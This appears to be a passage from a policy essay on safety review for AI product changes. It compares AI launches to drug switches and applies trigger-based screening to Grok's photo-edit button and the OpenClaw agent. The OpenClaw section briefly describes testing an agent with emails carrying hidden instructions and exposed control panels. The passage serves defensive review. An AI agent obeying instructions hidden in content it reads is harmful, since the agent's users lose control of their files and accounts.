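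Drug regulators can also approve part of a change. A medicine may become available without a prescription for one condition but still need a prescription for another. An FDA rule of December 2024, *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, lets a company propose an extra step to ensure that people choose or use a drug properly without a doctor. An AI company might similarly let everyone edit their own photographs but require the consent of anyone else in the picture.

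The comparison fails most clearly for deliberate misuse. Drug studies mainly test whether well-meaning people will harm themselves by mistake. Someone who intends to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to reveal this in a study, and the classmate would not be a participant. Medicines also have a limited list of approved uses, while people can ask a chatbot for almost anything. An AI product could change several times during a single trial, whereas a drug's formula may stay the same for years.

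Drug companies also need permission before they make the switch. AI companies mostly don't, and a regulator that had to approve AI products for every new audience would need far more staff and information than any regulator has now, so the studies would be easier to adopt than the approval requirement.

### Four ways to organise a review

There are several ways to check packaging changes without treating each one like a new drug.

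| Design | When it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by listed triggers | Before launch | Finds foreseeable dangers cheaply | A company can split up or relabel a change to avoid the list |
| Staged release with stopping rules | During launch | Measures how many people attempt misuse | Early users and their victims bear the harm |
| Monitoring | After launch | Finds uses that nobody predicted | Comes too late for harm that nobody can undo |
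| Duties on whoever controls distribution | Before or after launch | Reaches products from outside developers | Gives a few companies power over what others can offer |

The choice of triggers determines what screening can catch. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three. A large change in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. The company would also have to record and disclose any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or access to tools.

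This would catch many changes that don't alter the weights, but price, audience and placement aren't on the list of components. If Grok's edit button had produced the same pictures as the reply account, it might not have triggered anything. Abraham and Bucknall also expect some companies to optimise for the fixed prompts while their products change in other ways. Changing the prompts regularly would help but wouldn't solve the problem.

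In robotics, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a broader list of changes that may call for safety review, including new users, new ways of interacting and new rules about what a robot may do. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while a change in the robot's physical authority may require evaluating the whole system again. For software agents, permission to spend money or delete files would be a reasonable counterpart to physical authority.

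Releasing a feature in stages makes up for being unable to predict how much people will misuse it. In the invented example, offering the button to 1% of the app's users would lead to about 500 attempts and 50 harmful images in a month, with about 12 of those images in the first week. A company that had promised to stop after ten confirmed images would probably do so within about a week if it detected all of them, and within about a month if it detected a fifth. Those images would still harm real people, so the company should remove the foreseeable dangers before the first stage. A small group may also behave better than the public would, because its members see fewer examples of misuse to copy.

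Narayanan and Kapoor explain that monitoring has a considerable advantage over safeguards in the model, because someone investigating an account can look at hundreds of requests together, while a model usually has to judge each one as it arrives. But outsiders can do little of this work. Seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have both an API and a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version of a model its chatbot is running, so a researcher who found a sudden rise in harmful answers could not tell whether the company had changed the model.

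Distributors with safety duties could include app stores, social networks or companies that host models for others. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for detecting and reporting misuse. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Removing a large social network would have been a very broad remedy for a problem with one feature. A store could instead require developers to show that they had tested a feature before offering it in an update.

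Regulators can also object to a design feature directly. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features broke the Digital Services Act because they could push people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings meritless. The case shows that a regulator is willing to judge an interface by its effects on people, although it doesn't concern a chatbot.

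The best general design is probably screening by listed triggers, with a targeted test and a staged release for the changes it flags. A workable list might flag any change that:

- gives the system access to new data, tools or permissions;
- lets people act on someone else's content or accounts;
- makes results public by default;
- makes a capability available or visible to more than ten times as many people;
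- weakens a barrier that an earlier review relied on, such as a filter, a price or a human approval.

The tenfold threshold is arbitrary, and a company would have to adjust it as evidence accumulated. The exact threshold matters less than having someone answer the questions before launch and keep a record that a regulator can check.

### Grok's edit button

This screen would have flagged the edit button immediately because the button let anyone alter another person's photograph. PetaPixel reported that some users suggested posting pictures as GIFs so the button would not appear. The button may also have met the audience trigger, since it was much easier to notice than the earlier menu.

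In a simple targeted test, a tester could have uploaded photographs of consenting adults and asked Grok to undress them, in plain words and then in less direct ones. Grok had fulfilled such a request earlier that month, so even a short test would probably have exposed the problem. X could then have blocked these edits or limited the button to a user's own pictures while it fixed the filters.

Limiting the button alone would not have been enough, because the public reply account worked without it. A reviewer would have had to find every other way people could reach the same capability and apply the fix there too. X later left such a gap when it gave users a setting to block Grok from editing photos they uploaded. The setting covers only requests made by tagging Grok in a reply, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*.

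Nobody drawing up a list of product changes could have anticipated Musk's post. But if xAI loosened its filters in December, as some reports suggest, that would have been a separate trigger for review, and the review might have come early enough to prevent much of the surge that followed the post.

All this assumes that the company is willing to check. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could have run the test in an afternoon but might not have had the standing to delay a launch that the owner wanted. For a company like this, the screen would need a regulator who could demand the results and penalize the company if it had none.

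### OpenClaw

OpenClaw would have met the triggers from its first day because it gave existing models access to people's files, accounts and messages. In a targeted test, reviewers could have sent an agent an email with hidden instructions and tried to open its control panel from outside. These tests take little effort, and stricter default settings would have fixed some of the problems they revealed.

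It is much less clear who should have done the safety reviews, since OpenClaw began as Peter Steinberger's hobby project. Requiring a formal review from everyone who shares code that connects a model to an inbox would stop many harmless experiments and be nearly impossible to enforce. A rule that applied only after a project became popular would have left almost no time for review, because installations surged within days.

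Staged release would not have worked either. Once the code was public, Steinberger could not limit it to 1% of users or recall the copies people had installed. He could publish safer versions, but each person had to install them.

The companies supplying the models had more control over their own part. Anthropic or OpenAI could have noticed a sudden rise in requests from one scaffold and tested that scaffold, much as OpenAI once reviewed applications before they went public. They could also have warned customers or made confirmation of dangerous actions a condition of API access. But OpenClaw works with several companies' models, so a user who disliked one company's conditions could switch to another. Someone running an open-weight model would not need any company's permission, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open weights to future work.

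For OpenClaw, placing duties on distributors therefore looks more practical than requiring a review before launch. A company that rents out servers could scan them for open control panels and alert the customer, as security researchers were already doing from outside. This would not have protected anyone from a malicious email, but it could have led customers to close thousands of exposed panels without requiring a hobbyist to run a safety review.
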